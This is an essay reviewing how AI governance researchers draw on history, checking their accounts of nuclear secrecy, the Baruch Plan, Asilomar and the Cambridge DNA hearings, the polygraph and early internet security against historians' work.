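AI researchers deciding whether to publish dangerous results often look to Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who tried to keep nuclear fission secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Weart reconstructed the attempt from private papers and interviews. Early in 1939 Szilard, who had just moved to New York, asked physicists there to stop publishing on chain reactions in case the Nazis learned from their work. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", but later agreed to go along with the majority. By early April, Szilard and his friends had won over several American laboratories, prominent physicists in Britain and Niels Bohr, who had some doubts.

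The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They disliked secrecy and feared that rivals would publish first. A mistaken American news report had also led them to think the main result was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

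Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A senior physicist at Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By that summer Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, had arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones. The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that their findings stayed unpublished until after the war.

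Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Aidinoff and Kaiser tell a similar story in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In their account, Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet project, and his colleagues noticed that the papers were missing and tried harder to persuade Moscow. Aidinoff and Kaiser present nuclear secrecy as a cautionary tale for AI.

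The inference was clever, but it probably changed little. Rudolf Peierls, one of the physicists who first showed that a bomb was feasible, reviewed Holloway's book in *The New York Review of Books*. He wrote that it was unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had already obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also credit intelligence with arousing the Kremlin's interest. According to Holloway, even the stolen report had no effect for almost a year, because the Germans were advancing on Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after receiving information about German work.

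Holloway also mentions that Peierls published a method for calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction needs, though Peierls wondered at the time whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used the method in 1941 to estimate that ten kilograms would be enough for a bomb, which was more than Flerov could learn from the absence of papers.

So the missing papers are poor evidence that secrecy backfired, and withholding the carbon result may have done more good than the silence did harm. Weart claims only that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Holloway gives other reasons for Germany's failure, including that its scientific community was divided and that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was unclear about how much material a bomb needed. The useful lesson for an AI company is only that if its researchers suddenly stop publishing, rivals may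 guess that they have found something but won't learn what it is.

### Two races against opponents who were not running

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, has used nuclear history to warn against assuming that one is in a race. He and Christian Ruhl made the argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). During the Second World War, scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. In the late 1950s, experts urged it to build intercontinental missiles quickly because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Both fears were mistaken. Germany decided in 1942 against an all-out effort, and by 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Belfield and Ruhl conclude that the United States built dangerous weapons sooner than it needed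 to.

Neither man is a historian, but they avoid several of the errors that historians complain about. They don't blame the scientists of 1942 for not knowing what nobody in America knew, and they say the scientists were right to act on the intelligence they had. They also grant that some races are real and that not every mistaken race does harm. Their modest advice is to gather good intelligence about a rival and assess it soberly.

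Holloway's work supports much of Belfield and Ruhl's account of the German bomb project. He agrees that Germany essentially decided not to go ahead, and he has seen an estimate that the project employed only about 1,000 people. Belfield and Ruhl say Hitler made the decision in June 1942. Holloway instead describes an exchange that year in which Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious.

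The order of events is a bigger problem. Roosevelt told his advisers to explore a bomb in October 1941, after hearing about the British report, when Germany had not yet dropped out of the race. The German government had held a secret meeting on the military uses of fission as early as April 1939. So the race became illusory only after the Americans had started. Fear of Germany was also not the only reason to pursue a bomb. The British report had made one look feasible, and it persuaded Churchill to try.

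The missile gap comparison needs a similar correction. Belfield and Ruhl take their numbers from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate found exactly four Soviet missiles against about 40 American ones. The September 1961 estimate, since declassified, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, which is still far too few to justify the panic. American fears of a gap can't have brought about the first intercontinental missile, though they may well have led the United States to build more of them sooner. Eisenhower had given the American missile programme top priority in 1955, before anyone spoke of a missile gap. The Soviet Union also tested an intercontinental missile successfully in 1957, as the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) mentions, and the Americans didn't manage a full-range flight until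 1958.

In both cases, the programme also continued after the truth came out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but hardly anyone followed him. John F. Kennedy, who had promised to close the missile gap, learned in his first year as president that it did not exist, but by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. Belfield and Ruhl suggest that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. That may be so, but a government that has already built the factories and laboratories may find new reasons to use them. Anyone who applies the lesson to AI would need to plan how to stop a race as well as how to find out whether there is one.

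Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which Americans overestimated a rival, but there are also cases in which rivals were underestimated. Peierls recalls that in 1945 many Western officers and politicians expected the Soviet Union to need many years to make a bomb. It tested one in August 1949. History also cannot settle whether there is an AI race now. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl advised Americans not to panic, partly because the United States and its allies led in chips, talent and research. The best Chinese models are now only months behind the American ones, so an equally sober assessment today might lead to different advice.

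### Can an analogy be useful if the history is wrong?

Each of the uses that Hatz describes depends on the history to some degree.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the making of the bomb, expects key ideas about AI to leak even from a heavily guarded laboratory, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He argues that rivals would then stay close behind, and a team that put off its safety research until the last moment would have little time for it. The historian David Holloway confirms that the secrets leaked, since the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. But the Soviet Union took until four years after Hiroshima to test it. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium, and the project ran into serious trouble producing plutonium. The history therefore supports Ord's claim about leaks better than his claim about rivals. The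 Soviet trouble getting materials also gives some support to researchers who would rather control chips than ideas.

Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But researchers can get differences wrong as easily as similarities. For example, some works contrast today's disagreement about AI with a unified response to Hiroshima. If Röhrlich and Holloway are right, there was no unified response, and governments founded the IAEA without one. AI's lack of an event like Hiroshima would therefore be a bad reason to give up on an international agency.

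Concepts depend on history much less. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. They proposed that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Readers can judge whether this would work by asking how easily a state could detect and damage a rival's project, which doesn't require knowing the history of the Cold War. The history matters only if someone argues that the idea will keep the peace because it did so before. But even a clear concept can mislead when people apply it to a situation it doesn't fit, as when the Americans thought they were in a race with a German atomic bomb project that had hardly started.

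Researchers need the least historical evidence when they use a comparison only to widen the range of proposals. Hatz points out that Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, and that this makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss. For that purpose, it is enough that Bohr made the proposal and that powerful people heard it. Holloway began his book in sympathy with Bohr and finished it doubting that Stalin would ever have seen the bomb as a common danger, although he still thinks Truman should have told Stalin about it at Potsdam. A researcher can cite Bohr to get international control of AI onto an agenda whether or not Holloway is right, but she needs evidence about how Stalin would have responded if she also claims that the world missed its chance in 1945.

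## What do AI researchers miss in the history of biotechnology and regulation?

AI researchers who want an example of scientists controlling a dangerous technology usually look to biology rather than physics. In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published the "Asilomar AI Principles" in 2017. In 2023 it called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, much as the biologists had paused some of theirs.

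### Asilomar with and without Cambridge

In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) tells the usual story of the Asilomar meeting. In the early 1970s, biologists began to worry that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer. Many leading scientists voluntarily stopped their experiments, and a small committee of scientists recommended a worldwide pause in certain kinds of work. About 140 people came to Asilomar, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five delegates from the Soviet Union. They agreed that research should resume under restrictions, and American guidelines included those restrictions the same year.

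The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser follow the story for two more years in their essay for Issues in Science and Technology, which also covers nuclear secrecy and was prepared for a retreat on AI. In their account, almost everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's medical research, did not issue guidelines based on the meeting's recommendations until June 1976, and the guidelines applied only to researchers the NIH funded.

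On the evening of the announcement, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a special hearing. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. Biologists could join DNA on an ordinary laboratory bench at Harvard or MIT, in the middle of his city, whereas the Manhattan Project had worked behind fences in remote places.

Scientists, doctors, officials and other residents then spent months working out rules for the city. The research faced a complete ban if the new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board could not agree on rules that satisfied the city council. The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to people with no scientific training, and supporters of rival safety measures debated each other. Residents asked for more than the NIH required, including a biohazards committee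 and regular laboratory inspections. The council passed its ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. Ann Arbor, Madison, Berkeley and several other cities held similar debates, and none simply adopted the federal guidelines.

The two accounts disagree about who attended and when the guidelines appeared. Both could be right about attendance if the lawyers and journalists were a small minority. The date matters more, because dating the guidelines to 1975 leaves out the sixteen months officials took to turn a conference's advice into rules. Vermeer relies partly on the recollections of Paul Berg, who led the call for a pause, and Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines. Both are good witnesses to what scientists and federal officials did, but learning what happened in Cambridge requires other sources.

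In Aidinoff and Kaiser's account, which includes Cambridge, the scientists raised the alarm and drafted the first rules, but people they had not chosen then questioned those rules, added to them and made them law, reaching agreement under the threat of a ban. The usual story leaves Cambridge out, and so suggests that leading AI researchers should agree to pause and then write their own rules. An AI company that wanted to follow the fuller precedent would have to accept inspectors and a real chance that the public would say no.

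Self-restraint was apparently enough to make a small community of scientists pause their research for a short time. According to Berg, laboratories in universities and industry universally observed the pause. However, the Soviet government was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, even though its delegates had joined the consensus at Asilomar.

The ending of Aidinoff and Kaiser's account is also less well supported than the rest. Cambridge became such a centre of biotechnology that people called it "Genetown", and Aidinoff and Kaiser consider public participation essential to the trust that made this possible. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT. Ann Arbor and Bloomington held public debates too, and neither became a comparable centre. The ordinance didn't prevent an industry from growing, but showing that it helped would require comparing Cambridge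 with a city that had equally strong universities and no public review.

### The lie detector

Aidinoff and Kaiser contrast recombinant DNA with the polygraph, which spread with much less public control. In 1921 John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, improved an earlier device so that it recorded blood pressure continuously. He tried it while investigating the theft of a diamond from a boarding house where 90 women lived. One woman's blood pressure dropped sharply under questioning, and she confessed several days later. To Larson's chagrin, newspapers called his machine the "lie detector". August Vollmer, the police chief in Berkeley, hoped it would make policing look more scientific.

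Judges were more skeptical of the polygraph than employers were. James Frye, on trial for murder in 1922, said his confession had been forced out of him, and a polygraph test supported him. The judge refused to admit the result. A federal court then held that scientific evidence must come from methods that scientists generally accept, and that the polygraph did not meet this standard, but the rule did not apply to employers. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found only limited evidence that polygraphs worked, but estimated that employers outside the federal government were using them for more than a million hiring tests a year.

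Aidinoff and Kaiser think facial recognition is going the same way. American police forces can buy it without any regulation or common standard, and false matches have led to the wrongful arrest of several Black men. When a federal agency tested nearly 200 algorithms, almost all showed large differences between groups. False matches were a hundred times more common for images of West African men than for images of Eastern European men.

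The polygraph is useful evidence because it allows a comparison between courts and workplaces. The machine and scientists' doubts about it were the same in both, but only judges had a rule that made them listen to scientists. This comparison is closer than one between a lie detector and a laboratory technique, which differ in almost every way. It also implies a larger role for scientists than Aidinoff and Kaiser's main argument does, since the courts' rule depended on scientific opinion.

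Their account of the polygraph leaves out that in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. Democratic control of the polygraph's use in hiring did come, but 67 years after Larson's first case. That delay is a better warning about facial recognition than the claim that nobody ever stepped in.

### Three principles of their own

Aidinoff and Kaiser correct the lesson that others have drawn from Asilomar, then draw three principles of their own for AI: self-policing by researchers is not enough, oversight must extend beyond the research community, and reviews must recur. They grant that no historical case is a perfect analogy for the present, and ask readers to consider their cases side by side. Joseph Stieb's objections to portable lessons still apply to these principles, though to some more than others.

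The principle about self-policing works well as a correction. Anyone who cites Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern a technology by themselves is wrong about Asilomar, regardless of how closely AI resembles DNA. But Aidinoff and Kaiser also make the general claim that voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever" been sufficient. They discuss only two, the biologists' pause and Leo Szilard's attempt to stop publication on nuclear fission.

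They have less support for their claim that broad participation and regulation have "repeatedly proved necessary" to sustain innovation. Three cases can show that public oversight and innovation are compatible, but one counterexample could show that oversight isn't necessary, and the early internet may be one. Vermeer says the American government paid for much of the early research and let engineers set the technical standards, and he thinks this might be a best case of governance led by the private sector.

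Aidinoff and Kaiser's brief account of fingerprinting gives some substance to the call for recurring reviews, which sounds banal because hardly anyone opposes reviews. After well-publicised mistakes, expert panels reassessed the science, updated the recommended practices and changed how examiners trained. The swine flu programme of 1976 shows what can happen when no one has planned a time to reconsider. An official can learn from both cases to decide, before anything goes wrong, when a review will happen and who will carry it out.

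Aidinoff and Kaiser also defend their principles on the general ground that scientists are poor at predicting how people will respond to their inventions. The biologists did not foresee the public debate over DNA, and researchers did not predict the popular enthusiasm for the polygraph. This is a good argument for repeated reviews but a weaker one for giving citizens a say, since mayors and residents can't predict the future either. Vellucci had a better argument for including citizens, which was that everyone should take part because everyone stood to be affected. That argument is about fairness, and its strength doesn't depend on what happened at Asilomar.

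### Four models for AI

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or engineers had handled them. He highlights three themes: agreement on norms, the challenge of controlling software and knowledge compared with physical things, and cooperation between governments and the private sector. He then asks what AI would have to be like for each approach to fit.

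| Technology | What happened, in Vermeer's account | When the model might suit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Only ten states built or acquired weapons, far fewer than American officials had feared | AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on things that inspectors can monitor |
| The internet | Government funded it, then handed control to private bodies | AI poses little danger |
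| Encryption | Export controls harmed American companies and weakened security | Mainly a warning for governments tempted to control dangerous but accessible AI |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused, agreed on rules and resumed | AI is dangerous but cheap to develop |

Vermeer's lessons are more useful than a bare analogy because he states the conditions, as Jeffrey Record did when he compared Munich and Vietnam. Vermeer is also modest about the lessons. He concludes that AI is like all four technologies and none of them, and he quotes a warning that half of history's lessons are wrong but nobody knows which half.

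The missing history of Cambridge affects Vermeer's advice, though. For AI that is dangerous and cheap to develop, he suggests that trusted bodies such as the National Academies could help researchers agree on guidelines. He writes that in genetics such bodies clarified what researchers already thought and did not act as independent authorities. The Cambridge council was an independent authority and could forbid the work. A government that copied Vermeer's version would reproduce the consultation without the inspections or the threat of a ban. If dangerous AI became cheap, many developers would probably build it, and some would have no interest in joining a consensus.

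Vermeer acknowledges that agreement was easier in 1975 than it would be now. The biologists at Asilomar were a fairly small group discussing technical safety questions. Appeals in 2015 for a pause in editing the genes of human embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, and other researchers who had known of his work had not stopped it. Vermeer concludes that a pause in AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, and points out that many of those who signed the 2023 call for a pause ignored it themselves.

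Cambridge suggests another possible explanation, which is that the 2023 letter had no public authority behind it. But legal force would not guarantee success. The Chinese scientist broke his country's regulations and went to prison for it only after the babies had been born.

### California and the early internet

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models and asked a group of academics to recommend an approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew on the histories of tobacco, oil and the internet, with shorter examples of pesticides, building codes and seat belts. They say they concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and used documents from the time as well as later scholarship. They thank early readers from computer science, economics, engineering,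 information, law and public policy, but do not list history among the disciplines.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco and oil that AI companies should disclose what they know about risks and let outsiders check it. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and oil companies forecast global warming fairly accurately, yet both told the public that the science was uncertain.

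The companies in both cases had the knowledge at the time, so neither case depends on anachronism. Stronger regulation was also a real option. A bill in South Dakota had proposed a skull and crossbones for cigarette packets, but from 1966 they carried only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". There are slips, such as calling the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill "Bradford", but they don't affect the argument. A more serious doubt is whether AI companies behave like tobacco companies. Some people who commented on the draft thought AI companies were more cooperative, and Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't suggesting the motives are the same.

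The internet is Bommasani and colleagues' weakest case. They argue that its designers built it for a small, trusted community, that researchers warned about security, and that the government did too little before the flaws became permanent. Their main example is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. He wanted to count the machines on the network, but his program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. They write that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades earlier", and call the failure to act a "missed opportunity".

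The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called this "anachronistic reasoning gone wild" in a review of the draft. Its reviewer complained that the draft projected present knowledge into the past and assumed that someone had the power to act on it. The internet and its weaknesses did not yet exist in 1968, two decades before the worm. In 1975 there were no smartphones or personal computers, and nobody was planning a network for the general public. The reviewer concluded that there had been no opportunity to miss. Both disputed claims remain in the final version, and its summary of the feedback does not mention this objection.

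### What could anyone have known?

People knew about some of the dangers fairly early. *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973) warned users of the ARPANET, the Defense Department network that grew into the internet, that many sites lacked protection against remote intruders. People used their first names or initials as passwords. Two high school students in Los Angeles had already obtained the password that gave full control of one system.

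The evidence that Bommasani and colleagues cite is less relevant. They use a 1976 article's count of 339 computer crimes in a year to show growing concern about internet security. Theodore Linden, who wrote the article, worked at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency that published its own edition. In that edition, he explains that most of the crimes were simple fraud by employees with access to financial records. Linden was writing about operating systems, the software that runs a single computer. He thought their complexity made security very difficult and proposed redesigning them, but warned that many of his colleagues would disagree with parts of his approach. Officials were also working on the problem. Another National Bureau of Standards study from 1976 describes common flaws in operating systems, and its editors gave manufacturers lists of specific ones to correct.

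An official in the mid-1970s could have known that passwords were weak, that operating systems had security flaws and that outsiders had broken in, but not that billions of people would one day depend on the network. The Internet Governance Project is right that regulators had no authority over an internet that did not yet exist, but it overlooks the Defense Department, which paid for the ARPANET and could have set conditions for joining it.

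The worm made the gaps much easier to see. In *Computer Security* (1989), GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the worm had infected up to 6,000 computers but done no permanent damage. GAO also found that some sites had weak security, that repairs were hard to distribute, and that no central body handled security across the internet. The Los Angeles Times reported that responsibility rested largely with the sites that owned the computers.

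But the worm is poor evidence that early design had locked the flaws in. It spread by guessing passwords and exploiting errors in particular programs. Administrators could correct these problems without redesigning the network. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin provided better evidence in 1989. He described weaknesses in the internet's basic protocols, the rules by which its computers exchange data, that would remain even if every program worked perfectly. For example, some computers trusted messages based on the sender's address, which an attacker could fake. By then the protocols were so widely used that changing them would have been expensive.

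These dates suggest that the best defence of the California report is to move the missed opportunity from the 1970s to the years after 1989. The protocol flaws were in print, the auditors had recommended a group to coordinate security, and the National Science Foundation paid for the network's backbone until private companies took over in 1995. During those six years, officials could have made some security measures a condition of the handover. They already had the knowledge they needed, and would not have had to look much further ahead than the three or four years that the Internet Governance Project accepts as a limit for anticipation.

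That government might not have made the internet more secure. Bellovin recommended encryption as a broad defence, but the United States then treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Vermeer recounts that this policy slowed the use of encryption at home and encouraged engineers to build weak "export-grade" versions into their standards. These caused security problems that came to light as late as 2015 and 2023. Anyone who argues that early intervention would have secured the internet has to imagine officials with different priorities as well as better foresight. California's account of the internet leaves out encryption, though the two histories belong together here.

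The Internet Governance Project's alternative history has a similar weakness. The project's reviewer argues that government control would have protected telephone companies from competition and produced clumsy technology, citing OSI, a set of government-backed networking standards that lost to the internet's own. This is a good argument against letting governments design a network, but it doesn't show that requiring the network's users to choose better passwords would be a mistake.

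Vermeer calls the underlying difficulty the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. While a technology is new and easy to change, its risks are hard to see, and once they are clear, change is expensive. The Internet Governance Project emphasises how little is known early on, while Bommasani and colleagues emphasise the expense of changing course later. Much of what the California report recommends would reveal more about the risks: publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders test models and collecting reports of harm. None of these measures requires officials to predict what AI will become, and the history of tobacco supports them better than the history of the internet does.

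It is unclear how common these mistakes are. The reviewer at the Internet Governance Project chose the California draft as a guide to conventional wisdom about AI governance, but one report isn't enough to tell how often other researchers misdate what people knew. None of these works includes a survey of such errors, and Sophia Hatz sorted her 43 nuclear studies by the problems they address, not by the accuracy of their history. To estimate how common the errors are, historians would have to check a random sample of AI governance papers, including those that nobody has criticised.

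## What has work with historians given AI governance?

Most of historians' corrections to the precedents AI researchers cite came after the work was published, but in a few projects historians took part from the beginning. Such a project might produce a more accurate account of the past, or a question or option that nobody had considered. It might also change what a government or company does, but showing that it did requires separate evidence, because people can learn a great deal from a study without changing their plans.

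The most thorough of these projects is about the first attempts to put atomic energy under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe asked whether powerful people would set aside their narrow interests when a technology threatened everyone. Zaidi is a historian who had already written about earlier proposals for the international control of aviation. Dafoe, a political scientist, led the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University.

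### The Baruch Plan

When Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, he said hardly anything about how international control of atomic energy would work. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed introducing it in stages. Countries would begin by sharing basic science and then let United Nations inspectors see their mines and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A month later Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

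The State Department then asked a group of consultants for a detailed plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of it. The group assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. Under its plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an international authority would own the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress found acceptable, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed important parts of it. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a different plan.

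| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of materials | The authority owns all mines and refineries | Private industry mines and refines under inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up in stages, with no date for ending production | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
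| Protection against cheating | Plants spread among countries, so that no one gains if the agreement collapses | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe reconstructed these events mainly from the work of other historians, with some official documents. They relied most on *The Winning Weapon*, Gregg Herken's history of early American nuclear policy, and they acknowledge that they know much less about the Soviet side. In their footnotes, they usefully point out where historians disagree, for example over whether Baruch designed his plan as propaganda.

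### Shallow support and bad information

The United States officially proposed to give up the bomb when no other country had one, so it would be wrong to assume that no great power will ever consider such a thing. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the proposal partly to fear of the bomb and partly to the war, which had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed. New international institutions were also appearing, and scientists campaigned hard for control of the bomb.

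But support for the idea was shallow. Baruch wanted a deal only if it required no real compromise from the United States, and Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. Some officials favoured negotiations because the public liked them and because Moscow could take the blame if the talks failed. Given this history, AI researchers could learn more by asking what each politician would give up for a treaty than by counting how many favour one.

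Secrecy made the debate worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen what he had seen. He usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four. Bush and others expected a Soviet bomb much sooner than Groves did, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

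The public was interested but inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway. In October only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, but 67 per cent wanted the main powers to agree never to use the bomb. Anyone who cites a poll on AI treaties should therefore check the exact wording of the question. By October 1947 about 60 per cent believed that the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. They were wrong, but Groves, who knew more secrets than almost anyone, made a larger error in the other direction by expecting the Soviet bomb much too late.

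Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymaking as "muddling through". Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Baruch then made the veto his main issue, although critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Oppenheimer's group had mistakenly placed much of its hope in "denaturing", a treatment meant to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists soon called this impractical. The scientists who wanted international control spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians would run atomic energy at home.

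### Could it have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One obstacle was the order of the stages. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Inspection was another obstacle, because any scheme open enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb.

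The study is probably most useful to AI governance for what it shows about the problem of inspection. A country that opened its data centres to foreign inspectors might similarly expose the centres to theft or sabotage. Researchers can therefore look for ways to let inspectors check one fact without learning many others. That is worth doing even if AI resembles nuclear weapons in no other respect.

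The claim that failure was overdetermined is less secure. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have led to a different outcome. They list Stalin's death in autumn 1945 among the "distant" alternatives, since his successors might have been more accommodating. Stalin was 66 and in poor health then, so his death is the kind of single change that John Lewis Gaddis allows historians to imagine. Nobody can say whether his successors would have let inspectors in. But if the outcome depended that much on one man, it was more contingent than "overdetermined" suggests.

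### How much carries over to AI

The study lists eleven differences between the nuclear case and AI or its present circumstances, including the familiar ones about private companies and the shock of Hiroshima. A less familiar difference is that a country that can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more weapons, whereas better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being an advantage. Some of the differences have narrowed since 2021. For example, Zaidi and Dafoe contrasted nuclear secrecy with the openness of AI research, but the leading AI companies now publish much less about how they build their best models.

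Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions during the episode, rather than relying on how it ended. They conclude that history offers "only circumscribed lessons" for AI. This is a good answer to the objection that one event cannot support a general rule.

The report's layout undoes some of this care. Each chapter opens with general lessons, for example that secrecy "will play a central role" in any discussion of how to govern a powerful technology. The evidence comes afterwards, and according to the introduction, readers may skip it. A hurried official who skips it will get the kind of packaged axioms that Joseph Stieb warns against.

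One of the suggestions shows why the evidence matters. Zaidi and Dafoe advise people who want idealistic policies to look for officials who are about to leave office. Their main example is Henry Stimson, the war secretary, who argued for international control just before he retired in September 1945. The other is James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who they say was demoted that December and set up the Acheson–Lilienthal committee as one of his last acts. But Byrnes remained secretary of state until January 1947. Stimson is the only remaining example, and he had already changed his mind about the bomb several times in 1945.

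Although a historian co-wrote the study, it also mistakenly describes Truman as considering a preventive strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, when Eisenhower was president. This doesn't affect the main argument, but it is a reason to have someone else check the history even when a historian is a co-author.

### A philosopher's history of the bomb

The same centre published a companion study of the years before Hiroshima, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), which examines how five countries tried to build the weapon. Ord had no historian as co-author, so comparing the two studies gives some idea of what a historian adds.

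Ord, who took much of his story from two books by Richard Rhodes, writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt of his ideas in 1944. Zaidi and Dafoe, who cite a specialist article on Bohr's campaign, say that Bohr only thought he had, and that Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. They add that Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces. Their version fits better with what happened in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr watched.

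The two studies also differ on how much the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945, helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it helped little, because Soviet spies had already supplied most of the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful and note that the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Both could be partly right. The leaders of the Soviet project may have learned little from the report, but a printed book could reach thousands of engineers who would never see the spies' documents.

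Ord makes a more serious mistake about the end of the war with Japan. He says that the Allies' demand for "unconditional" surrender arose from a slip of the tongue by Roosevelt in January 1943, and that people were too proud to correct it. But the demand was deliberate policy. Roosevelt had told his military chiefs about it earlier that month, and Churchill had consulted his cabinet about it. It came to look like an accident because Roosevelt himself later said that the phrase had popped into his mind.

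Elsewhere, Ord handles contingency well. He divides the making of the bomb into steps and grades the difficulty of each, partly by how many countries failed at it. This helps him avoid treating the American route as the only one. For example, no country separated uranium with centrifuges during the war, but small teams did so soon afterwards with existing engineering techniques. Ord concludes that the method could have worked earlier. He also shows how much could depend on one person. The American programme was short of money and badly run until Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew over to ask why nobody had responded to a British report on the bomb. The head of the American committee had filed it without showing it to his scientists.

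Ord calls the five national programmes "something of a natural experiment", but they influenced each other, which the cases in an experiment should not do. Britain shared its results with the United States, Soviet spies stole from both, and refugees from Hitler strengthened the American effort while weakening the German one.

Ord's firmest conclusion is that spying makes it unsafe to put off AI safety research, but the slow progress of the Soviet bomb casts doubt on this. He raises another objection himself, that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and answers it with what he calls a guess.

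Ord's work also suggests that one of the most valuable secrets of the war was that an atomic bomb would work, since governments hesitated to spend a fortune on something that might fail. AI companies could easily overlook that announcing a breakthrough, even while withholding every technical detail, may tell rivals what they most need to know, which is that it can be done.

### Case studies over lunch

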